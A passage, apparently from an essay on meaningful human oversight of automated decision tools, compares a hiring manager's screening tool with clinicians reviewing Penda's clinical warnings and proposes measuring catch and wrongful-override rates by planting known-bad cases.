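| Freedom from penalty | Can she disagree without suffering for it? | Mostly, though Penda has compared clinicians by unresolved warnings | Unknown |
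| Measured catch rate | Has anyone tested how many errors she catches? | Partly, as experts reviewed 1,000 warnings and the responses | No |

A high score on one requirement cannot make up for a complete failure on another. The hiring manager has full authority and could open any candidate's answers, but this does not help a good candidate the tool has marked red.

The clinical officer's position is better, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that Penda showed clinicians how their rates of unresolved warnings compared with their peers', which encouraged them to take good advice but also made a clinician who rightly ignored a bad warning look worse. Penda could avoid this by counting only warnings that an expert had judged correct. The second is that only 42 of the 1,000 warnings were unsafe or inappropriate, which is too few to measure precisely how often clinicians catch bad warnings.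 An estimate of 50% could be off by 15 percentage points either way. Planting bad warnings in old or invented cases would give a better estimate without putting patients at risk.

Whoever makes the promise should state both the catch rate and the wrongful override rate. If the hiring manager's employer has neither, it could add 50 strong applications wrongly marked red and 50 weak ones correctly marked red to the pile, then count how many of each he puts through.
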